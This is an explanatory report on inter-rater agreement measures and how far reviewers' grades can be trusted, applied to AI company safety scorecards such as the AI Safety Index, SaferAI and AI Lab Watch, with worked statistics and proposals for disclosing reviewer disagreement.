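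In the example, the three parts are 1.67, 0.5 and 0. One reviewer's grades have a reliability of 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77, and the average of both reviewers' grades has a reliability of 0.87. If only the ranking matters, severity drops out of the formula and the reliability rises to 1.

| Measure | Result for the same eight grades |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 |
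| ICC, one reviewer | 0.77 |
| ICC, average of both reviewers | 0.87 |
| ICC, ranking only | 1.00 |

A publisher could truthfully report any of these numbers, so a claim that reviewers "agreed well" means little unless the publisher names the measure.

### When most grades are an F

The choice of measure matters even more when nearly every mark is the same. Suppose two reviewers each grade ten companies, and give only Ds and Fs. In one case almost every company fails. In the other, the grades are evenly mixed:

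| | Both give F | Both give D | Reviewers differ | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly F | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Evenly mixed | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the mostly-F case, each reviewer gives nine Fs and one D, but the Ds go to different companies. Two people who assigned those grades at random would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of court judgments, describes this as a textbook problem with kappa. When one grade dominates, expected agreement is close to observed agreement, and tiny changes in either can change kappa a lot.

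The last column is Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for such cases. Gwet objected that kappa's baseline treats every mark as if the grader had assigned it at random. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different baseline. With only two possible marks, that baseline is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of marks that are Fs. It is 0.18 in the mostly-F case, because lopsided marks lower AC1's baseline instead of raising it as they do kappa's.

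*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), which scores AI models for analysing maps and satellite images, has an extreme example. On one attribute, two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models, and on another they agreed on all 14. Kappa was 0.00 for both. (If every score is identical, the formula actually divides zero by zero, so a kappa of 0.00 there is only a convention.)

The same thing happens in much larger studies. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists judged the criticisms independently. These pairs agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.12, while AC1 was 0.81. On a common scale, that kappa counts as "slight" agreement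 and that AC1 as "almost perfect".

The explanation is that the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct. Working backwards from the published figures gives roughly the following counts, if both scientists in a pair were equally ready to call a criticism incorrect:

| Who wrote the criticisms | Both say correct | Both say incorrect | Scientists differ | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
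| Human reviewers | 470 | 11 | 87 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 273 | 25 | 42 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

In the first row, about 90.4% of all the judgements are "correct". Two scientists who said "correct" that often at random would agree 82.6% of the time, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.847 - 0.826}{1 - 0.826} \approx 0.12 \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.847 - 0.174}{1 - 0.174} \approx 0.81$$

The counts suggest that the low kappa reflects real disagreement and shouldn't be dismissed in favor of AC1. Of the 98 human reviewers' criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 11. Of the 67 AI reviewers' criticisms that at least one rejected, both rejected 25. The scientists agreed much more often on which of the AI's criticisms were wrong, a difference that the AC1 values of 0.81 and 0.84 don't show.

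Statisticians disagree about how to handle the problem. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, says that AC1 tends to be more stable when one mark is much more common than the others. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 isn't a replacement for kappa, because it estimates something different. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) attributes to Kraemer and colleagues the older view that high reliability is always hard to reach when the subjects are very alike. On that view, a low kappa fairly reflects how difficult the task is.

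When most companies on a scorecard fail, percentage agreement or AC1 would help show whether the reviewers agree that failure is widespread, and kappa would help show whether they agree on the exceptions. Publishing the counts would be better still, because readers could then calculate whichever measure they wanted.

### How closely experts agree on complex material

The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' grades confidential, so the best guide to how much they might agree comes from other fields where several experts have judged the same complicated material.

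In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. They had a 90-minute session to practise and compare their ratings, then rated the answers separately on eight five-point scales, with a detailed description of every point. Across all the scales, reliability was 0.269 for one psychiatrist's ratings and 0.525 for the average of all three. By a common rule of thumb, reliability below 0.40 is poor.

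The psychiatrists disagreed most on whether an answer was clear enough about the limits of AI. One gave a high rating only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203 on this scale, because two ratings of the same answer were typically further apart than two ratings picked at random.

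Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists had different but coherent outlooks. One put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether the user would seek help, and one stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues therefore doubt that more training would have fixed the problem. Three people are too few to show how common such differences are, and people can invent tidy explanations for their ratings. But the pattern on AI's limits is too regular to be the result of carelessness.

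The NeurIPS conference has twice tested its reviewing by sending about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger repeat in 2021, in which committees didn't know that a paper had a duplicate. The committees differed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

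The same experiment also shows how rare marks affect agreement. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers respectively for special presentations, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Counting all the papers that neither committee picked, they agreed on almost 95% of the 882 papers, but this was only 8% better than chance. (The paper gives the disagreement as 5.8%, but its own counts work out at 5.4%.)

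Some of the disagreement about acceptance was over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the conflicting decisions for their views after they had seen the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the replies, they considered the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Scorecards have similar borderline cases, such as OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C.

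*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports one investigator's explanation that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but had no common way to turn a number of weaknesses into a score. Reviewers who turn facts about a company into a letter grade face much the same task.

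*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by two of the researchers (Carnes and Pier, 2017), reports agreement before and after the reviewers met in panels. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so discussion made members of the same panel agree more with one another without bringing different panels closer together.

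The NIH had funded all 25 applications in the study by Pier and colleagues, so they were all good, and reviewers had only small differences in quality to detect. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that leaving out the weaker applications lowers reliability even if reviewers are just as careful. It estimates reliability at above 0.6 for applications of all levels of quality from the NIH and another organisation. So the study by Pier and colleagues is good evidence that reviewers struggle to separate good applications from slightly better ones, but poor evidence that they can't separate good from bad.

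The same distinction appears in the largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Reviewers' scores were closest together at the Foundation Dam, but reliability was lowest there because the applications all got similar scores. The Kavli Trust's reviewers were almost twice as far apart on average, but their reliability was higher because its applications varied much more.

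| Study | What the experts judged | Reliability of one expert | Reliability of an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 AI answers | 0.27 | 0.53 for three experts |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Grant applications at four funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 for three to five experts |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | 882 research papers | About 0.3 | 0.58 for a committee |

The last row uses the correlation between the two committees' average scores before discussion. The figure for one expert is calculated assuming three reviewers per committee.

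Experts sometimes agree more than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports very high agreement among reviewers of European research grants, even before they discussed the proposals, though this may be partly because most proposals were good and scored highly. Agreement can also depend on quality. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers made the same funding judgment on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but on only 33% to 35% of the best ones. If company reviewers behave the same way, they will be more likely to agree on an F for a company that has published almost nothing than on a C+ for one that has published a lot. But the range of scores that counted as poor was much wider in that study, which made agreement on poor applications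 easier.

### What averaging buys

Averaging makes grades more reliable because reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out, while the differences between companies remain. Suppose the variance due to companies is *V* and the variance due to reviewers is *E*. One reviewer's reliability is *r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*). The average of *n* independent reviewers has only *E*/*n* of reviewer variance, so its reliability is

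$$R_n = \frac{V}{V + E/n} = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If one reviewer's reliability were 0.27, as it was for the psychiatrists, averaging would give these results:

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.90 |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for any scorecard. Reviewers of AI companies may agree much more or much less than psychiatrists do.

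The first few extra reviewers help the most. Going from one reviewer to four adds 0.33, and going from four to seven adds only 0.12. If reviewers agree even less to begin with, a panel of normal size may not be enough. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, had 412 scientists review 48 proposals and estimated that three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2. It would take twelve to reach 0.5. (The NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals too, so the objection about similar quality applies here as well.)

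Reliability also depends on which companies a panel grades. If the variance between companies were half as large and the reviewers stayed the same, the reliability of a seven-person average would fall from 0.72 to 0.56. A panel could therefore be good at separating the top of the AI Safety Index from the bottom but poor at ordering the companies in the middle.

The formula assumes that reviewers make separate mistakes. It treats any mistake they share, such as one from a grading sheet, as a real difference between companies, so a reliability of 0.72 would not mean that the grades were 72% accurate. (The *r* here is the correlation between reviewers' grades, which is good to have. The correlation of 0.3 in the earlier example of a seven-person panel was between their errors, which is harmful.)

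Forscher and colleagues point to another way reliable scores can mislead. Reviewers agreed somewhat more about the quality of applicants than of projects, perhaps because they could count an applicant's past grants and publications. Reviewers of AI companies could similarly agree closely if they all counted published policies, whether or not those policies made anyone safer.

### How far off could a panel's average be?

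It is also possible to express disagreement in grade points. Suppose that reviewers' grades for a company in one domain have a standard deviation of one full letter, or 1.0 points. The uncertainty of a seven-person average, known as its standard error, is then

$$\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.38$$

If the publisher could recruit many panels of seven from the same pool of experts, about two-thirds of the panels' average grades would fall within 0.38 points of the pool's average, and about 95% would fall within 0.74. With panels of four, about two-thirds would fall within 0.50 points. These figures are again illustrative, because they assume a spread of one letter grade.

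Averaging six domain grades into an overall score makes it much less uncertain than a single grade only if a reviewer who is strict in one domain isn't especially likely to be strict in the others. A generally severe reviewer lowers all six grades, so the overall score is too low as well.

Severity does much less damage to comparisons, because it lowers every company's score by about the same amount. The table shows the standard errors for different mixtures, if the same seven reviewers grade both companies in every domain and the total spread within each domain stays at one letter:

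| Share of reviewer variance due to severity | One company's overall score | Gap between two companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.38 | 0 |

So for a given amount of disagreement, more severity makes a company's letter less certain and its rank more certain.

It is unclear which row would best match a panel of AI experts. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 NeurIPS scores, general strictness or generosity accounts for only about a sixth of reviewer variance, and reviewers' opinions of particular papers account for nearly all the rest. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. But the psychiatrists' average ratings on AI's limits differed widely, from 2.1 for the strictest to 3.8 for the most lenient.

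Differences between reviewers other than severity can still distort a ranking. If a reviewer marks Meta down in several domains for releasing its model weights, neither averaging over domains nor comparing Meta with Anthropic will remove the effect. The table is based on the assumption that such opinions vary independently from domain to domain, so it understates the uncertainty of the gap between companies if reviewers hold consistent views about particular ones.

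## What scorecards disclose about disagreement

Only the reviewers' individual grades would show which of these patterns fits the AI Safety Index, and only the Future of Life Institute has them. The institute publishes averages and a selection of comments. Other scorecards have even less disagreement to disclose, because SaferAI's researchers settled most of their differences before publishing and AI Lab Watch has only one scorer.

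### What each edition contains

| Edition | Results for each domain | Reviewers per domain | Individual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Letters and scores | At least four | Not published |
| July 2025 | Letters and scores | Not stated | Confidential |
| December 2025 | Letters | Not stated | Confidential |
| July 2026 | Letters | Not stated | Confidential |

(The December 2025 row describes the web page and the two-page summary.)

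None of these publications gives a range or a standard deviation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, doesn't mention confidentiality in its account of the grading process, but it still reports the results as averages. On its July 2025 web page, the institute said it keeps individual grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment". For the next two editions, it repeated the rule without the reason and replaced the domain scores with letters.

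### What the averages give away

Losing the domain scores matters because a score can reveal something about the grades behind it. The simplest case is a score of 0. No grade is worth less than an F, so an average of 0 means that everyone who graded the company gave it an F. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published eleven Fs for individual domains, and seven of them had a score of exactly 0. In the other four cases, such as OpenAI's 0.67 for existential safety, at least one reviewer must have given a passing grade. (A zero was less conclusive in the 2024 transparency domain, where the survey penalty could have lowered Meta's score to 0.)

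The July 2026 scorecard has 18 Fs but no domain scores, so readers can't sort the Fs this way. They can still work out a little from the overall scores. Mistral's 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to at least 1.95. Its only D- contributes less than 1.0, so its five Fs must add up to more than 0.95. Each F is below 0.7, so at least two of the five weren't unanimous.

The July 2025 scores also suggest how many people graded each domain:

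| Domain | Scores of the seven companies | Simplest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 0, 1.0, 0.35, 0 | Two reviewers |
| Current Harms | 2.8, 3.0, 2.5, 1.5, 1.65, 1.0, 0.85 | Two reviewers |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.15, 2.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | Two reviewers |
| Existential Safety | 1.0, 0.67, 0.77, 0.23, 0.33, 0, 0 | Three reviewers |
| Governance & Accountability | 3.7, 1.7, 1.0, 1.85, 0.85, 1.35, 1.35 | Two reviewers |
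| Information Sharing | 3.7, 3.0, 3.0, 2.3, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | One reviewer |

Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so the average of two grades is always a multiple of 0.05. All 28 scores in the four domains marked "two reviewers" are multiples of 0.05. Three or five reviewers couldn't have produced all the scores in any of these domains. Four or six could have, but it would be very unlikely. With four reviewers, about half of the averages should be values such as 2.125, which rounds to 2.13. If each of the 24 scores above zero had an even chance of being a multiple of 0.05, the probability that all of them would be is about one in 17 million.

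In Existential Safety, xAI's score of 0.23 is possible only with three or six reviewers. If there were three, one gave xAI a D- and the other two gave it an F. In Information Sharing, every score exactly matches the value of a letter grade. This would always happen with a single reviewer, but the institute refers to "reviewers" when discussing the domain, so there may have been several who agreed closely.

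This inference could be wrong if the institute rounded some scores in a way it didn't describe. But the same arithmetic, applied to the five 2024 domains without a survey penalty, rules out a panel of two or three reviewers, which is consistent with the institute's statement that there were at least four.

If the inference is right, most of the July 2025 domain grades came from two people, although the panel had six. If we again assume that reviewers' grades have a standard deviation of one letter, the standard error of a domain score is 0.71 points with two reviewers, compared with 0.41 with six. Readers can't make a similar inference for the two later editions, so they can't tell whether the number of graders has gone up.

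### How much disagreement an average can hide

Even with an exact score, readers usually learn little about the spread. There is a mathematical limit to the dispersion, which follows from the ends of the scale. Any grade *g* lies between 0 and 4.3, so *g*² is never more than 4.3*g*. If the average grade is *m*, the average of the squared grades is therefore at most 4.3*m*. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the standard deviation σ satisfies

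$$\sigma \le \sqrt{4.3m - m^2} = \sqrt{m(4.3 - m)}$$

It reaches this limit only if every reviewer gives either an A+ or an F. For a C+, the limit is about 2.1 points, or 2.1 full letter grades. For an F, it is at most 1.6 points.

The table shows some invented panels of seven:

| Individual grades | Average | Published letter | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven C+ | 2.30 | C+ | 0 |
| B, B, B-, C+, C+, C, C- | 2.43 | C+ | 0.46 |
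| Four B+, three D | 2.31 | C+ | 1.14 |
| Four A+, three F | 2.46 | C+ | 2.13 |
| Seven F | 0 | F | 0 |
| Two C, five F | 0.57 | F | 0.90 |

The third panel is plausible, though the fourth is unlikely. In Risk Assessment in July 2026, some reviewers could have read the line on external review literally and given the three leading companies a D, while others gave them a B+. The published C+ would be the same if every reviewer had given a C+.

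The limit is more useful near the bottom of the scale. Meta scored 0.17 for existential safety in 2024, so the standard deviation of the reviewers' scores can't have been more than 0.84. Published scores can therefore show that reviewers agreed a company was very poor, but not that they agreed it was mediocre.

### Traces of dissent

The written findings contain some hints of disagreement. In its domain findings for July 2026, the Future of Life Institute says openly only once that reviewers "diverged", in this case over how to treat the lack of whistleblowing evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. All three got an F for governance, so their grades don't show the disagreement.

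Other differences are easier to miss. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest set of risks, while one credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research. These opinions are compatible, and the three remarks may come from fewer than three people. In Safety Frameworks, one reviewer dismissed some companies' voluntary commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Signing such commitments raised some grades, so at least one other reviewer presumably disagreed.

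The institute often says whether a remark came from one reviewer or several, which helps, but it doesn't do so consistently. Two opinions gain supporters between the domain findings and the more widely read parts of the same report:

| Opinion | In the domain findings | Elsewhere in the report |
|---|---|---|
| A retreat from pause commitments has "undermined safety frameworks across the board" | One reviewer, about Anthropic | "Reviewers" in the key findings and "the panel's assessment" in the conclusion |
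| Efforts on existential safety are "entirely inadequate" | One reviewer, about Anthropic's plan, which the reviewer also called "sensible" | "Panelists", about efforts by four companies |

Other reviewers may well have agreed with both opinions, and the institute has seen all their comments. But someone who reads only the key findings will think the panel reached a collective view, when the report identifies support from only one person.

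Repetition can also make one reviewer's opinion look more widely shared. In its July 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer four times as having "very low confidence" in companies' ability to detect dangerous capabilities. It attributes the remark to one person each time, but variously calls that person a reviewer, a panellist and an expert, so a reader could easily think three people had said it.

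Even perfectly attributed quotations couldn't show how common a view is. If all seven reviewers thought a company's plan was inadequate but only one wrote it down, the institute could truthfully write that one reviewer found the plan inadequate. It could write the same thing if six thought the plan was good and one objected. Written justifications are optional, so reviewers who like to write will supply more of the quotations, and staff then choose the ones that seem most important or best expressed. The number of graders in each domain is also missing, so readers can't tell whether one reviewer is half of the graders or one of seven.

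The institute could fix much of this by sending reviewers the draft findings, asking which ones they agree with, and reporting how many agree with each. Readers would learn far more from "five of seven reviewers agreed" than from another quotation.

### The case for secrecy

The Future of Life Institute gives candour as its reason for confidentiality but doesn't spell out the argument. A fuller version might be:

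1. If individual grades were public, reviewers would face pressure over them.
2. Some reviewers would change their grades because of the pressure.
3. This would do more harm than keeping the grades from readers.
4. So the institute should keep individual grades private.

The first premise is plausible. AI companies fund academic research, give researchers access to models and hire their students, so a professor has something to lose by giving a company an F. Reviewers could also feel pressure to grade harshly, since one who gave OpenAI an A might face disapproval from colleagues in AI safety.

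Telling one company that it failed when its competitor passed is more personal than criticising the industry in general, which some reviewers already do in public. On the Future of Life Institute page for December 2025, Russell and Maharaj both criticise AI companies as a group under their own names.

The second premise is harder to judge because publicity can also improve grades. A reviewer who might have to defend a D will probably read the evidence more carefully and give better reasons. The effect could differ between reviewers, since annoying Google may be riskier for a younger researcher than for a senior professor with a permanent post.

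The third premise is reasonable when the institute withholds named grades, because readers mostly don't need to know who gave which grade. The argument is much weaker for withholding anonymous spreads. If a company learns only that seven reviewers' grades had a standard deviation of 1.1, it can't put much pressure on whoever gave a low grade, because it doesn't know who that was.

### Could someone identify the reviewers?

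Anonymity is weaker in a group of seven whose names, and often opinions, are public. If six reviewers gave a company a C and one gave it an F, the company could make a decent guess about who gave the F, but it couldn't confirm the guess unless the reviewer or the institute told it.

If only two people grade a domain, each can work out the other's grade by doubling the published average and subtracting their own. The July 2025 domain scores would have allowed this wherever there were two graders. Publishing a standard deviation as well would let anyone work out both grades, though not which reviewer gave which.

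Reviewers' anonymity also depends on whether readers can link one reviewer's grades to each other. Suppose the institute published every grade under a code such as "Reviewer 4", and only Reviewer 4 gave Meta a C- for its safety framework. If that person mentioned the grade, readers could look up all their others. The domains that Reviewer 4 skipped would also be a clue to their identity. If the institute instead published a separate spread of grades for each company and domain, the same remark would reveal only that one grade.

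The current practice doesn't fully protect panellists' anonymity either. In the July 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute writes that one panellist gave Anthropic the highest score for risk assessment and refers to "her assessment". Readers can combine the pronoun with the panellists' biographies to narrow the possible graders from six to three. This is probably harmless, but it reveals more about an individual's grades than a table of standard deviations would.

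### How other panels handle it

Several organisations with more at stake publish individual judgements:

| Panel | Who makes the judgements | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy | Thousands of experts on different countries | Each expert's ratings under a code, with no names |
| US Federal Reserve | Up to 19 named officials | Each official's interest-rate projections as unlabelled dots |
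| Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Philadelphia Fed | A few dozen forecasters, many of them named | Each forecast under a code that readers can't match to a name |
| Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee | Nine named members | Each member's vote, by name |

V-Dem publishes its experts' individual ratings even though it has the strongest reasons for secrecy, as some of those experts live under governments that punish critics. However, it can hide each expert among thousands of others, which a panel of seven can't do.

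The Federal Reserve is a closer match for the index. Its officials are few and well known, and investors can make or lose a lot of money depending on what those officials think. The Fed protects its officials by not linking each one's dots across years, so readers can't tell whether the same official has the highest projection in consecutive years. Analysts still try to match the dots to officials' speeches, and sometimes they are probably right. The Fed publishes the dots anyway so that the public can see whether officials broadly agree.

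The Bank of England discloses the most about disagreement, but its members are paid public officials with fixed terms. Volunteers who grade companies in their spare time lack that protection, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to disclose as much.

### A minimum disclosure

The index could copy the Federal Reserve's approach with very little extra material. For an edition with nine companies and six domains, it would need to publish:

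| Item | Numbers to publish | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers in each domain | 6 | How much one person's grade matters |
| Each company's domain scores, to two decimals | 54 | How large the gaps behind equal letters are |
| Standard deviation of each set of grades | 54 | Whether reviewers agreed or split |

These 114 numbers would fit on one page. Readers couldn't use them to separate a reviewer's general severity from disagreement about particular companies, because that requires knowing which grades came from the same reviewer. But the institute could do that calculation privately and publish the result.

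Domains with fewer than four reviewers would need more protection, so the institute could publish one typical spread for the whole domain instead of a figure for each company. It should also tell reviewers about the new rule before they grade, and ask past reviewers for permission before releasing anything about their editions, since they were promised confidentiality.

The calculation would take minutes, because the institute already has to collect every grade to work out the averages. The more serious drawback is that the first row might show how few people graded some domains, and the institute might then have to recruit more graders.

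## Do different scorecards agree with one another?

Two scorecards that use yes/no questions already report how often two people gave a company the same score before they discussed their scores.

### Two scorers, one set of documents

In the White House study, two of the four authors separately scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and gave a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), according to Wang and colleagues. All four authors then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a final score for each.

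The authors mainly blame the commitments, which were vague and fitted some companies better than others. Companies also published very different amounts of detail. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. The authors decided that the company must name such a team and show that it gives the team enough resources, authority to act, or both. Two careful people could easily disagree about what "enough" means. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

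The scorers also wrote more specific criteria as they ran into disagreements, so a new pair using the final criteria would probably agree more often.

One unclear rule can affect many scores at once. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The authors counted membership as joining a forum for sharing information, but not as sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met that second indicator. If one scorer had counted membership toward both indicators, that alone would have caused 14 disagreements.

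On average, the scorers disagreed about seven indicators per company. OpenAI finished one indicator ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google, so the order of the top three could easily have depended on how the authors settled a few of these disagreements.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method inspired the White House study, does better. Each of its 100 indicators comes with notes and an example of an adequate disclosure. For the 2025 edition, two team members independently scored 13 companies. Wan and colleagues report that the two disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores and also settled these by discussion. Agreement was 89.4%, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023.

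Stricter definitions may have helped the scorers agree. Companies used to get a point for any clear description of what their model could do, even an incomplete one. To get that point, they now have to list the capabilities they specifically trained it for. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, so the scorers weren't answering the same set of questions as before.

Correcting for lucky matches makes the difference between the two projects look larger:

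| Scorecard | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| White House study | 75.6% | About 0.51 (estimate) |
| Transparency index, 2023 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 89.4% | About 0.75 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that both scorers awarded points at the same rate. That rate is 53% for the White House study, from its final results, and about 31% for the 2025 transparency index, from the average score before companies replied. The same method gives a kappa of 0.68 for the 2023 index, close to the 0.67 that Stanford CRFM published. Wang and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", but a kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" on the scale that Stanford CRFM used.

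These figures measure how consistently people judge evidence but not how well they find it, because the scorers in both projects worked from a shared collection of documents. If the search missed a policy, the scorers would probably each give a zero, which would count as agreement.

Six companies didn't submit a report on their own practices, so Wan and colleagues searched for the information and had an AI agent search for it too. The agent found more relevant information than the team on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the team found more on 8. The scorers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, so gaps in the search seem to be at least as common as differences in judgement, although not every gap would have changed a score.

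### Letting companies contest their scores

Companies can catch some of these mistakes. For the first transparency index, Stanford CRFM sent each company its 100 scores, with the sources and reasons, and invited it to dispute any score using information already public.

In 2025 all 13 companies received their initial scores, including those that hadn't submitted a report. They had a week to reply, and many followed up with long email exchanges or meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators. Their scores rose by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19 points.

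Some of this increase came from new disclosures, which the index is meant to encourage. But companies have much more reason to dispute a zero than to give back a point they didn't deserve, so this process mostly corrects scores that are too low. It also favours companies that can spare staff to argue their case. Wan and colleagues found that companies that engaged more scored considerably higher.

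The Future of Life Institute's account of its grading process doesn't include a stage for contesting grades. Even letting companies check their grading sheets would help. Alibaba Cloud, for instance, would probably have noticed the misplaced survey answer under its name in 2026.

### Comparing the rankings

Five companies appear in both the December 2025 AI Safety Index and SaferAI's paper. The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute and Stelling and colleagues, with each company ranked among these five:

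| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Difference in rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.67) | 1st (34%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.31) | 2nd (33%) | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (2.08) | 4th (20%) | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 4th (1.17) | 5th (16%) | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5th (1.10) | 3rd (21%) | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings match. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With *n* companies and a difference *d* between each company's two ranks,

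$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

This match is only weak evidence of agreement because it covers just five companies. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 would match the index's order at least this well, so a random ranking would do as well about 12% of the time.

The result also depends on near-ties. If Meta had scored 0.08 points more in the index, it would have passed xAI and the correlation would have been 0.9. If Google DeepMind had also passed Meta in SaferAI's ratings, where it was one point behind, the two rankings would have been identical. But if OpenAI had passed Anthropic in SaferAI's ratings, where it was also one point behind, and nothing else had changed, the correlation would have dropped to 0.6. Meta overtook xAI in the July 2026 index, so the correlation between that edition and SaferAI's paper is 0.9.

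The correlation also depends on which companies are included. SaferAI's paper leaves out Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud because they had no published frameworks. Adding them with scores of zero raises the correlation from 0.7 to about 0.8, although the two scorecards disagree just as much about the original five companies.

The two yes/no scorecards agree much less. Six companies appear in both the White House study and the 2025 transparency index, and the correlation between the two rankings of these companies is about −0.3. IBM came first of the six for transparency but last in the White House study, while OpenAI came first in the White House study but fifth for transparency. The projects share two authors and use similar methods, and each project's own scorers agreed fairly well with one another.

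The two scorecards probably differ because they cover different things. IBM can earn many points in the transparency index by describing its training data and energy use, which the White House commitments don't cover. The evidence also comes from different dates. This comparison is fragile too, because leaving out IBM changes the correlation to about 0.3.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch covers companies' safety practices more broadly than SaferAI does. Stein-Perlman grouped the criteria into categories and weighted both by their importance for safety and by how much the evidence reveals about them. Stelling and colleagues quote overall AI Lab Watch scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta.

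The order of companies varies a lot by category. In a copy of the site from July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. Weighting these categories differently could therefore change the overall ranking.

Stein-Perlman was the only scorer, so there is no agreement rate to report. Rescoring a sample of criteria a few months later, without looking at the original scores, would have tested Stein-Perlman's consistency, but not whether anyone else would give similar scores.

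On the site, Stein-Perlman endorses "the words more than the numbers". When the scorecard came out, a reader asked below Stein-Perlman's announcement what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. The question also matters for comparing scorecards, because the same percentage doesn't mean the same thing on AI Lab Watch and SaferAI. Both give Google DeepMind 20%, but one gives Meta 5% and the other gives it 21%.

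### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues note that their ranking differs from the other two but argue that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other". The other two assessments also consider factors such as safety research and model cards. In the frameworks themselves, Meta makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion.

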